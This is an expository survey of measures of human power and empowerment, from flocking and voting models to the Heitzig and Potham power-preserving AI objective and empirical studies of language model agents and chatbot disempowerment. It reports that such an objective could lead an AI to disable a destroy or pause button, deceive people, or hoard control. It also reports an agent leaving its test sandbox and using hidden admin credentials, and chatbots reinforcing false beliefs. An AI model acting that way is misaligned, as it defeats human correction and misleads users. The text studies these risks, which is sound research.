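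In another run, 99 agents maximised the empowerment of one chosen leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader moved in the opposite direction to the others, which lined up with each other and gave up their freedom to turn. By this measure, the leader's influence consisted of control over its own heading, although it did not direct the others. They increased that influence most by being as unlike the leader as possible. A total for the group would have to weigh the leader's gain against 99 losses, and channel capacity doesn't determine those weights.

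Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with a 2019 simulation by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents tried to keep as many different future views open as possible. Those agents flocked together and moved in one direction, although their objective sounds almost the same as empowerment. Their outcome variable was their view of their neighbours rather than their own heading. A bird should stay with the flock if it wants a varied view, but avoid neighbours that share its heading if it wants to control that heading. Each simulation's result follows from the outcome variable its designers chose, so neither shows whether real birds want a varied view or control of their heading.

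### Agreement and lost influence

As agents in the Vicsek flock align, each one loses influence because it can no longer turn away from the others and stay away. The flock as a whole can still turn. The pull between neighbours depends only on the difference between their headings, so nothing resists a left turn that all 125 agents make at once. An interference channel gives each agent a separate outcome and does not account for turns they make together, so it counts the whole change as a loss.

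Agreement among voters has a similar effect, even without any pull. If the other 100 voters each vote yes with probability 0.9, the chance of a tie is about 5 in 10²⁴. Nobody has any measurable influence on the result, including the roughly 90 people who get what they want. A researcher tracking individual empowerment over ten years would see much the same collapse whether the public had come to agree on a question or an official had started to ignore the ballots.

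Joint capacity distinguishes these two histories, since it stays at 1 bit in the first and falls to zero in the second. It is less useful for a group drifting from one to the other, as when the official ignores the ballots only on questions where opinion is nearly unanimous and the result would have been the same anyway. Counting how many people would have to change their minds to reverse the result gives a little more detail. If 61 people vote yes and 40 vote no, 11 of the majority could reverse the result by switching sides. If the vote is 91 to 10, it would take 41. Once the official has stopped counting, no number of switched votes can change the result, and voters can discover this from the results only if many of them switch.

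## A formula for the power of a whole population

The sum of voters' individual capacities rises when one voter takes over every decision. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed a total that penalises such concentration. A year later, their *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derived a very similar formula from a list of axioms. An AI system using such a formula would estimate the power of everyone it affects, combine the estimates into one number and favour actions that raise this number in the long run.

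Channel capacity has no clear link to goals and no rule for combining the values for several people. Heitzig and Potham therefore start from individual power, in which the exponent ζ sets how much reliability matters. The underlying model of human behaviour can include a person's habits and expectations, such as the expectation that others will drive on the right. When the system calculates one person's power, it averages over all the goals that everyone else might have.

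### Adding people together

The total for a population is

P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξ × I))

where I is a person's individual power in bits. The parameter ξ (xi) is above zero, and a larger value makes the total depend more on the people with the least power. Suppose that ξ = 1 and that people can attain their goals for certain and at once. Each person then contributes one divided by the number of goals open to her. Two people with 3 bits each can attain 8 goals each, so the sum is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, and P is 2 bits.

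| Individual power | Sum of contributions | P |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, 3 and 3 bits | 0.250 | 2.00 |
| Two people, 5 and 1 bits | 0.531 | 0.91 |
| Two people, 20 and 1 bits | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| Two people, 20 and 0 bits | 1.000 | 0.00 |
| A million people, 3 bits each | 125,000 | −16.93 |

The first two pairs both have 6 bits between them. The second pair can attain more goals, 34 compared with 16, but its P is lower because one person can attain only two. However much the stronger person gains, P never exceeds the weaker person's power. One person's loss is easier to offset when people have many options. If someone with 100 options loses one, two more options for another person with 100 make up for it, as do five more for a person with 200.

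The formula also ranks majority rule above dictatorship. Suppose 101 people each want a proposal to pass or fail, and vote accordingly. The formula averages over other people's goals, which makes their votes equivalent to coin tosses, so under majority rule each person gets her wish 54% of the time. With ζ = 2, P is −7.44. If one member decides everything, she always gets her wish, the others get theirs half the time, and P falls to −7.65.

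### Where the formula comes from

The derivation starts with three mild requirements. The total must depend only on how much power people have, not on who they are. It must rise whenever anyone's power rises. People who have the same power in two situations must not affect how the totals of those situations compare. A 1959 theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu then implies that the total is a function of a sum, where each term is the same function applied to one person's power.

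Adding an all-powerful person must also leave the total unchanged, so the curve must level off at zero as power grows. A delay that lowers everybody's capabilities by the same factor must not reverse any comparison. Only a straight line, an exponential that keeps growing and an exponential that levels off meet this condition, and of these only the last can level off at zero. Finally, a single person's power over two unrelated parts of life must add up, so the outer function must be a logarithm.

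Heitzig and Potham also require either that the total rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one, or that some losses be impossible to make up. Neither requirement is needed, because only one of the three shapes levels off. A critic who thinks the formula gives too much weight to equality would therefore have to reject the requirement about the all-powerful newcomer or the one about delays.

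The requirement about delays never applies, because no delay can lower all of a person's capabilities at once. Her list of goals must cover every state of the world, so the state she is in always meets at least one goal, and her capability for that goal is exactly 1. One repair would be to delay only the goals she has not yet attained. If each state meets exactly one goal, the same reasoning then leads to a slightly different curve, which falls without limit as a person runs out of goals she could still reach. The two curves nearly agree for people with many options and differ most for people with few, who matter most to the total.

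### Populations of different sizes

By this measure, a million people with 3 bits each score −17, lower than a single person who can do nothing, who scores 0. Every newcomer with limited power adds to the sum and so lowers P. Values of P for populations of different sizes therefore cannot be compared, and an AI system that could influence the number of births would have a reason to prevent them. If the modeller removed people from the sum when they died, each death would raise P. Keeping the dead in the sum with 0 bits avoids this, but births would still lower P.

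Averaging instead of summing would give the million people 3 bits. It would also break the requirement about the all-powerful newcomer, because the newcomer would raise the average. Heitzig and Potham work with a fixed set of people. They expect larger settings to raise problems of population ethics and of who counts as human, but do not propose an answer.

### The last bit

The formula can protect people who have almost no power left. If ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one can make up for taking away the other's bit. The contribution of the person who loses the bit rises from 0.5 to 1, while the other's can fall by at most 0.5. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in 2025 for this reason, and connect it to the idea of minimal individual rights in social choice theory. The argument is that someone who can still say yes or no to an operation should not lose that choice because a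 millionaire would gain a thousand new ones.

The protection is guaranteed only against gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 other people who start with 1 bit. At ξ = 1 that is one person, and if two others rise from 1 bit to slightly more than 2, their gains outweigh the loss. In a population of a million with 3 bits each, a gain of six millionths of a bit per person would also outweigh it.

ξ would have to be about 20 to protect one person against gains to a million others who start with 1 bit. Hardly anyone except the weakest would then affect the total. An AI system would raise one person from 1 bit to 1.05 bits although this would cut another from 10 bits to 1.06. Even at ξ = 1, the same small gain would justify cutting the second person from 10 bits to 5.8, or from 1,024 options to about 56. Heitzig and Potham grant that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme.

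A right seems a better fit here than a very large ξ, because it could forbid removing a person's last choice and leave the other trade-offs to a milder formula. The right would have to specify which choices it protects, since the formula gives every goal equal weight.

### Time and uncertainty

The system has to compare whole futures, so it combines the totals P for successive moments:

T = −log₂ (sum over steps t of γᵗ × 2^(−η × P at step t))

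The factor γ gives later steps less weight, and η sets the aversion to inequality between moments. With η = 1 and no discount, two steps at 2 bits give 1 bit, while a step at 1 and a step at 3 give 0.68. When the future is uncertain, the system averages 2^(−ρ × T) over the possible futures and takes minus the logarithm again to get the long-term total, L. With ρ = 1, an even chance of 0 or 4 bits is worth 0.91 bits, less than a guaranteed 1 bit. The axioms for these two calculations allow several shapes, and Heitzig and Potham choose those that favour steady power and low risk.

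The sum over time has the same fault as the sum over people. Every further step adds to the sum and lowers the total, T, so a history that stops early scores better than one that continues. In a world with one person who has 2 bits, and with γ = 0.99, T is about −4 after 100 steps but 2 if the world ends after the first step. The modeller can prevent this by treating an ending as a lasting state in which the person has no power, which gives about −6 over the same 100 steps. The toy models in both papers treat comas and destroyed machines this way. In a large model that a program had learned from data, somebody would have to check that every kind of ending was treated like this.

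The formula combines power across people first and then across time. It therefore gives the same score to two people who take turns having 5 bits and 1 bit as to a pair in which one person always has 5 bits and the other always has 1. Heitzig and Potham describe the reverse order, which can distinguish these cases, but they prefer their own for practical reasons. For instance, it gives a figure for humanity's power at each moment.

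The AI system chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β × its long-term total), so when β = 5, an action that is better by 1 bit is 32 times as likely. Compared with always taking the action with the highest total, this guards against actions that only look good because of an error in the model. However, the system sometimes takes an action it rates as worse. With β = 5 and two actions 1 bit apart, this happens about 3% of the time.

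### Behaviours proved in toy models

Heitzig and Potham prove that a system with this objective would behave in four particular ways. Each proof concerns a very small invented situation with one person.

The first result limits the best menu to about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β is now the person's own reliability. With ζ = 2, the best menu has about six options at β = 2 and about two at β = 1. A system that assigns someone a low β would therefore offer her fewer options, even if that estimate is wrong.

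The second result is that the system would sometimes ask for confirmation. A person wants either A or B but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The system commits itself to act only after she has given the same answer k times in a row, and starts again if her answers differ. Each answer takes one step, and her factor for delay is 0.99. The two papers treat delay slightly differently, and their formulas give these capabilities:

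| Matching answers required | Capability, 2026 formula | Capability, 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.984 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.988 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.980 |

The system asks back once under the 2026 version and twice under the 2025 version, because the earlier version leaves out the delay of the final, successful round. Both calculations assume that the system cares only about the person's present power and that her mistakes are independent. The second assumption fails for someone who has misread the question or who clicks "yes" on every dialogue box, since she will repeat the mistake however often the system asks.

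Third, Heitzig and Potham prove that it is at least as good for the system to announce its plan and commit to it as to follow the same plan without doing so. For example, a person facing two unlabelled buttons, one for tea and one for coffee, gets the drink she wants half the time. If the system labels the buttons and commits to what each one does, she always gets it. The proof assumes that the person is perfectly rational, the system always takes the best action, and the plan is simple enough to communicate.

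Heitzig and Potham sketch a method for choosing what each button should do in a system with only a few buttons. It starts with one random goal per button and finds the best plan for each. It then repeatedly assigns every possible goal to the button that serves it best and improves each button's plan for its new group of goals.

### A pause button and a destroy button

The fourth result addresses an old question in AI safety, whether a machine would let people switch it off. The person has more power while the system is running. Working pause and destroy buttons also add to her power, because they let her decide whether the system runs. The system can disable either button. It usually leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently.

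The system keeps the pause button enabled only if the person rarely uses it. In a simulation, her power was 100 with the system's help and 90 without it, and the system kept the button enabled if the chance of a pause at each step was below about 1 in 11. That threshold depends on a mistake in the 2026 paper, which gives the 100 and 90 in bits but treats them as numbers of options in the calculation, as the 2025 version did. A person who goes from 100 bits to 90 keeps only one option in 1,024. With the paper's formula for P and ξ = η = 1, the system would disable the button unless the chance of a pause was below about 1 in 1,000.

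In both versions, the more a person relies on the system, the rarer her pauses must be for the button to keep working. The model also treats a pause as a random event in which she loses the system's help. But people mostly want to stop a machine when they think it is making a mistake, and in that case the system's estimate of how much it helps them is in doubt. The result is therefore weak evidence that people could correct such a system when they needed to.

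Heitzig and Potham work through a case similar to the destroy button, in which the system can give a person a pill that puts her in a permanent coma. The pill gives her an extra option, but taking it leaves her with only one. If she has 100 options while awake and γ = 0.99, the system withholds the pill unless the chance that she takes it is below about one in a million per step. Most people would want a machine to be this careful with such a pill, but the same formula penalizes any irreversible choice that leaves her few options, whatever her reasons for making it.

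### Behaviours without a general proof

Other predictions rest on examples or intuition. Heitzig and Potham expect the system to follow social norms such as driving on the right, because people who rely on a norm reach their goals more often when others follow it. They also expect it to teach people skills, share information and moderate conflicts fairly, but they do not analyze these predictions.

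They expect the system to split money equally between two people unless power rises steeply with money. In a 2025 example, a person's power in bits is the square of her share. An equal split gives each person 0.25 bits, for a P of −0.75. Giving all the money to one person yields a higher P, −0.58, so the system would do that. The formula favours equality of power, which can require dividing money unequally.

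### One person behind a locked door

The 2025 paper has the only computed experiment with a learning system. A simulated person in a small gridworld wants to reach a cell behind a locked door that only a robot can open. Every open cell is a possible goal, and the robot does not know which one the person wants.

The program first learned how a person heading for each possible goal would behave. It then trained the robot to raise the person's power, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and discount factors of 0.99. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and stepped aside to let the person through.

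This shows that a program can learn from the objective in a small world. The experiment had only one person, so it did not test the formula for a population. It also did not test the advantage over channel capacity, because opening the door lets the person reach more cells and so raises her empowerment as well. The researchers report no comparison with another objective. The 2026 paper contains no learning experiments and leaves methods for large worlds to a later paper.

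### Costs that the proposal concedes

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the system might deceive people. In their example, two people each want something and can either insist or give way. If both insist, each succeeds one time in six. If only one insists, that person always succeeds and the other succeeds one time in three. If both give way, each succeeds three times in four. Each person therefore does better by insisting if the other gives way, and by giving way if the other insists.

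With accurate beliefs, one of them insists and the other gives way, and P is −3.32. If the system convinces both that the other will insist, both give way, and P rises to −1.83. Lying does not itself lower P, because capability depends only on the probabilities of what happens. Heitzig and Potham say that the better result might justify the manipulation, but they also suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the system predicts. The example covers only one encounter. People who met repeatedly would find out that the system had misled them and would have less trust in its later announcements, including its commitments.

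The system might also gather power as a by-product. Suppose it opens boxes of ten switches, of which four have labels that people can read. It gives those four to a person and keeps the other six, because handing over switches that nobody can use would delay the next box. After five boxes, the person controls 20 switches and the system controls 30. The system has no use for its switches, but P measures only human power, so nothing in the objective limits how much the system holds. If one of its switches could destroy the world, there would be some chance of the system pressing it, because its choices are partly random.

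One suggested safeguard is to have the system assume that at each step it might break down or start minimising human power. Heavy reliance on the system would then lower the total. Nobody has tested this safeguard, and its strength would depend on the probability the designer chose for these failures.

Every figure also depends on the model of human behaviour. If the system mistakes a person with β = 2 for one with β = 4, it offers her about 54 options, and she finds the right one 12% of the time instead of 60%. Heitzig and Potham call for independent teams to attack the approach, including its models, and for trials with real people. They leave open whether effects such as manipulation are undesirable, since the system would cause them only when they raised its measure of human power. That defence assumes the measure is right, which is the point in dispute.

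A less ambitious use would make the total a lower limit instead of a target. An assistant could help its user in the ordinary way, but only through actions that are not expected to take the long-term total below what it would be if everybody's present power lasted. It would then have much less reason to deceive people or collect switches. However, the limit depends on people's present power, so if that power fell through bad luck, the assistant would have no duty to restore it.

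### Goals that people share

The total depends only on the power of individuals. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention the alternative of calculating every group's collective power over goals its members share and basing the total on all of these, but they do not develop it. One obstacle is the number of groups, which doubles with each additional person and is about 10³⁰ for 101 people.

The omission matters most in large populations. In an electorate of a million people whose goals are equally likely to be "yes" or "no", a voter gets the result she wants 50.04% of the time under majority rule. If an official secretly replaces every result with a coin toss, she gets it 50% of the time, and P falls by about 0.002 bits. Applying the same formula for power to the electorate as a single agent that could have chosen either result gives a loss of 2 bits.

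## Measuring influence in real AI use and in whole societies

The figures in bits so far came from games, simulations and invented examples, where researchers knew the probability of every outcome or could sample outcomes freely. Studies with real people instead counted landings and the suggestions people accepted. Nobody knows the probability of every outcome for a busy website, a person's conversations with a chatbot or a national economy, so researchers estimate influence from records of what happened or substitute something easier to observe.

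### The influence of an AI agent

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, stay closest to the original measure. They study language model agents that read a description of the situation, choose an action such as clicking a link, and read the result. Developers usually test such agents on benchmarks, but these sets of tasks are expensive to write and cover only the goals their writers thought of. Song and colleagues propose effective empowerment as an additional test that needs no goals. They expect agents with more influence over later states to do better on tasks on average.

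The calculation measures the AI agent's influence and does not include any person's choices, so a high value does not show whether the agent's user has gained or lost control.

Text makes the estimate harder because many sentences can describe the same situation. A program that counted distinct descriptions would treat "agent is located at x=2,y=1" and "agent stands at x,y=2,1" as two different states. The method, called EELMA, therefore uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then estimates influence by contrastive learning, as the kitchen assistant did.

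The researchers checked the estimates in two games where they could calculate the answer directly. In one, the agent crosses a 5 by 5 grid with boxes in the way. The other is the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four disks and three rods. The estimates and the direct calculations ranked situations in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When a language model reworded the descriptions, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits in the grid and 0.13 bits in the puzzle, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 bits for counting.

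In the games, Song and colleagues could also compute the true channel capacity, using the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. As they added boxes or disks, the agent's effective empowerment fell further below this capacity, and its rewards fell too. This comparison isn't possible on a real website, because computing the capacity requires knowing what would follow every possible click, including clicks no agent makes.

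### How influence relates to performance

In the two games, agents with more influence earned more reward. Agents that could not write out their reasoning before acting did worse, and their influence fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

The results were more mixed in realistic software. Song and colleagues ran four models on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on test copies of websites. The sites were a code-hosting site, a forum, a shop and the shop's administration pages. On three of them, the rank correlation between influence and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. The shop showed no relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on finding the right page. Across all four sites together, the correlation was 0.39, still higher than the correlations for measures of how varied the agents'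 behaviour was, which ranged from −0.04 to 0.16.

In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model had influences of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits on airline tasks, in the same order as their rewards. Two unrelated rankings of three models would agree one time in six. On retail tasks the order reversed. The models completed only 3% to 7% of these tasks, and the smaller ones invented tool commands. Different invalid commands produced different error messages, which the method counted as influence, the same fault as in the board of useless switches.

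Influence was also a poor guide to Qwen's performance on the forum. Qwen had about as much influence as better-performing models because in 40% of its runs it left the test copy and visited real websites. This failure of the measure is more useful, because a safety evaluator would want to know about those visits and a task score would only have shown that the agent failed.

Song and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect an agent gaining access to a system. They hid the login details for the shop's administration pages on another page. One agent found them and logged in in 137 of 182 runs. The estimated influence of typing a valid username or password averaged 0.268 bits, against −0.094 for invalid ones. The true value can't be negative, so the method underestimated the influence of invalid entries by at least 0.09 bits on average. The difference between the two averages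 is still large enough to flag a successful login, and nobody had to list logging in as a risk beforehand.

One could estimate a person's empowerment by treating her requests as the actions and her files, orders or messages as the outcomes. This estimate would share the weakness of effective empowerment, that it is zero for someone who always asks for the same thing, and it would require records from many occasions. Song and colleagues note that their measure misses an agent's influence on what other people believe and decide, which is how a chatbot is most likely to affect its user.

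### Conversations that could disempower the user

*Who's in Charge?* studies this kind of influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the Claude chatbot from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper considers a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

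In one example, someone has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature, which she would not have done herself. Or it might write a public comment at her request that does not express her position.

The researchers could not observe people's true values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small Claude model first filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger Claude model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three kinds of distortion. It also rated four conditions that might increase the risk, such as emotional attachment to the chatbot or a personal crisis.

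The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a program that always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. The filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. This potential mostly came from the chatbot agreeing with what the user already believed, for example that strangers were following her, and less often from invented facts. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

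The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, and found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. Some users regretted sending messages that the chatbot had written for them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because a person who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot. People who had taken on false beliefs mostly did not regret it, and they rated their conversations more favourably than average.

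### Change over time

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in a different sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual disempowerment rose in the summer and fell towards the end of the year.

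Part of the rise came from a growing share of conversations on personal topics, but the rate also rose within those topics. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out at about the time of the sharp increase, but the researchers do not attribute it to them, because the rise took several months. Users may have become more willing to talk about personal problems, and the people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, if better models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people would have left ratings to complain, and personal conversations would make up more of the sample. The trend therefore shows a change in rated conversations and is only weak evidence that people in general were losing influence.

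### Why these ratings are not bits

*Who's in Charge?* defines disempowerment by what happens to people, not by what they are able to do. In the forest example, the person who sent a comment that misrepresented her counts as disempowered, but her information-theoretic empowerment has not fallen because she could have written her own. Conversely, a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values counts as empowered under the paper's definition, although he has very few options. Likewise, someone who knows that her lever is disconnected has accurate beliefs but zero bits of influence over the lamp.

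A rating describes one conversation, while mutual information describes a pattern across many. Suppose a chatbot writes messages for people deciding whether to leave a partner, and half of them want to leave. In one version, the message matches what the person wants 90% of the time, so the person's wish and the message share 0.53 bits. In the other, the message announces a break-up 90% of the time whatever the person wants, so the two share no information. A rater who reads a single conversation sees a complete message in both cases and may rate them the same.

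In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) test chatbots instead of studying their users. They define human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future through action, which is close to empowerment. However, they score six chatbot behaviours that they expect to support agency: asking clarifying questions, not manipulating the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries. A language model writes messages from imaginary users, and another scores the chatbots' replies.

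In one test, a statistics student asks for help with a problem without being given a direct explanation. Each reply starts with ten points and loses seven for giving the complete solution, four for asking no guiding questions, and more for other faults, with a minimum score of zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored ten for suggesting a small experiment and asking questions about it, while the older Claude 3 Haiku scored zero for explaining the answer.

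Across 25 models, support for agency was low to moderate. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. In that test, users express unusual values, such as a fondness for palindromes, and the chatbot loses points for steering them towards more conventional ones, such as money.

The choice of behaviours and the seven-point deduction for a complete solution are judgments, and other choices would be reasonable. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced user may prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question, and the coding assistant that stops at unpredictable text was an attempt to avoid such questions. Sturgeon and colleagues present the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and discourage people from treating it as an objective measure of agency. If a chatbot's score rose from four to eight, that would not mean its users had twice as much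 influence.

### A minimum that a company could compute from its logs

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measurement that is in bits and uses the kind of records that companies already keep. It gives a minimum for goal revelation, the information that the course of events carries about what a person wanted. The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide the logs into separate interactions, and label each with the goal the person was pursuing, out of a list of N possible goals.
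2. Calculate p, the share of interactions in which the person's goal came true.
3. Count how many of the N goals came true in each interaction, whether or not anyone wanted them. Divide the average by N to get q, the chance that a randomly chosen goal would have come true.

Goal revelation is then at least

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For example, an online help desk might offer ten services, such as refunds and changes of address. Customers get the service they want 80% of the time, and an average interaction produces two of the ten possible outcomes, so q is 0.2. The minimum is 0.8 × log₂ 4 + 0.2 × log₂ ¼ = 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 bits. If events always revealed which of the ten services a customer wanted, goal revelation would be log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

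The formula works because mutual information measures how much real pairs of goals and outcomes differ from pairs matched at random. If we randomly paired customers' goals with outcomes from the logs, the outcome would satisfy the goal only 20% of the time. Recording only whether the two match discards other information about the interaction. This can shrink the measured difference but never increase it, so the full mutual information is at least 1.2 bits.

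Empowerment is never smaller than goal revelation, so these customers also have at least 1.2 bits of empowerment in each interaction. Although the logs don't show what would have happened if customers had made other choices, they still give this lower limit, but no upper limit.

The table shows the minimum for other versions of the help desk.

| Share who get what they want | Chance that a random goal comes true | Minimum |
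|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 3.32 bits |
| 80% | 8% | 2.22 bits |
| 80% | 20% | 1.20 bits |
| 80% | 50% | 0.28 bits |
| 50% | 20% | 0.32 bits |
| 0% | 20% | 0.32 bits |

The measure is the same in the last two rows, although half of the customers get what they want in one and none do in the other. This is because a help desk that reliably avoids a person's goal also reveals something about that goal, like the drinks machine with swapped buttons. Anyone who uses the measure therefore has to report whether p is above or below q.

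The measure is also low when the outcomes would have happened anyway. A help desk that provided all ten services to everyone would satisfy every customer but have a minimum of zero, because the same things would happen whatever the customers wanted.

A few thousand interactions would give a fairly precise figure. With 1,000 interactions, the uncertainty in the 80% success rate adds a standard error of about 0.05 bits. Labeling the interactions is a bigger problem, because somebody has to decide what each customer wanted and whether it happened. The formula also assumes that all ten goals are equally common, which isn't true of real requests, but an analyst could sample the same number of interactions for each goal.

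The most serious problem is that the logs only include what people ask for. Suppose the company makes refunds nearly impossible and customers stop requesting them. The failed requests disappear from the logs, and the success rate goes up. The success rate also goes up if a chatbot talks people into wanting something else and then provides it. *Who's in Charge?* would count such a conversation as distorting the person's values, but the logs would record it as a success.

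Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the measure to monitor a system but not to train it, because a system rewarded for its own score would corrupt the measurement. A help desk trained this way could steer people towards requests that are easy to satisfy. A company that publishes its score has a similar incentive, so an outside auditor should probably choose the list of goals.

### Indicators for an economy, a culture and a state

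Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system trying to take power. People currently influence these systems explicitly, through acts such as voting, boycotts and strikes. They also influence them implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought and so have to provide much of what people want. As AI systems replace people, firms and governments would have less reason to provide what people want. Losses in one area could also cause losses in another, for example if companies that profit from replacing workers use the money to influence policy.

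About 60% of US economic output goes to paying for labour, a share that has been stable for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. A large and lasting fall in either share could be a rough sign that the economy depended less on people.

One could derive similar indicators from the argument for the other two systems, the state and culture. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens, so one could track the share of government revenue from taxes on people's work. For culture, one could track how much of what people read, watch and listen to comes from human authors.

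Such shares are easy to follow over time, but they don't measure how much difference people's choices make. If the government assigned everyone's job and selected the goods they had to buy, labour and consumer spending could both remain high while people chose very little. Similarly, consumers could still receive 70% of output in a country where most of them bought whatever an AI system recommended.

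People's share of the economy can also fall while their options increase. Suppose an economy grows tenfold, mostly to build and run AI systems, and consumer spending doubles. Consumer spending falls from 70% to 14% of the economy, although people can buy twice as much as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and consider it a great loss, because people would no longer direct most of the economy's resources. A measure of what each person can do in their own life would increase. Both assessments are accurate, but they use different outcome variables.

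### No single seat of control

Treating a whole society as one agent raises another problem, because its parts may have incompatible goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. A person or organisation in control must be able to set and change its goals, notice what is happening and respond, and have enough different responses for the problems it meets. Its parts must also work towards compatible goals. The paper applies these conditions to individuals, organised groups and humanity.

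They argue that humanity has no central authority, stated aims or designed process for keeping it on course. Its aims emerge as billions of people debate, trade and imitate one another. Humanity can still act together at times, though nobody can decide on its behalf that it will. For example, when scientists found that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer has been gradually recovering.

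Humanity has no single decision-maker, so a joint capacity calculated for all eight billion people would include influence they have no way to use. As with the voters, separate figures for each person would leave out much of what people can do together.

The distinction between influence available and influence used also matters at this scale. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market for business access to language models. Suppose 1,000 managers each face the same yes-or-no question. If they decide independently, their decisions can carry up to 1,000 bits. If each follows one of three models, and each model gives everyone the same answer, the decisions carry at most 3 bits. The managers' capacity is unchanged because they can still ignore the models.

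### What an estimate for a society would require

The works on society-wide loss of influence by Kulveit and colleagues and by Chin and colleagues do not rely on a figure in bits. Calculating one would first require a list of the choices that count. People influence society by voting and buying things, but also by changing jobs, protesting, moving abroad and having children. Each choice can be described in more or less detail, and more detail can only raise the capacity or leave it unchanged.

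Measuring influence across a whole society would also require an agreed list of outcomes. If the list included every brand of shampoo on sale, the estimate could be very high even in a country whose citizens had no say over war or taxes. Excluding trivial outcomes requires deciding what matters to people, and people disagree about that.

The hardest part to obtain is the table of probabilities linking choices to outcomes. Records show what followed the choices people made, but capacity also depends on choices they rarely or never make. Suppose a government kept a policy unchanged through 49 ordinary years and dropped it in the one year with a general strike. With only one strike, a standard 95% interval for the chance that a strike succeeds runs from 2.5% to 100%, so the capacity of the choice between striking and not striking could be anything from 0.01 bits to 1 bit. This range also assumes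 that the strike caused the change. The government may already have been weak that year, which could explain both the strike and the new policy.

The table can also change without anyone noticing. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the workers. If a company could replace them with AI systems, a strike would lose most of its force, but the company's records would look the same until the workers went on strike. Kulveit and colleagues fear this kind of loss, and data on ordinary behaviour would be unlikely to reveal it.

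Testers could fill part of the gap for services that deal with one person at a time, though not for a general strike or a national election. An auditor could send testers to a benefits office or a company's chatbot, each with a randomly chosen goal, including goals that real users have stopped asking for. Random assignment would make the goals equally common, as the formula of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues requires, and the auditor would know what each tester wanted. However, testers may achieve more than a tired or frightened applicant can.
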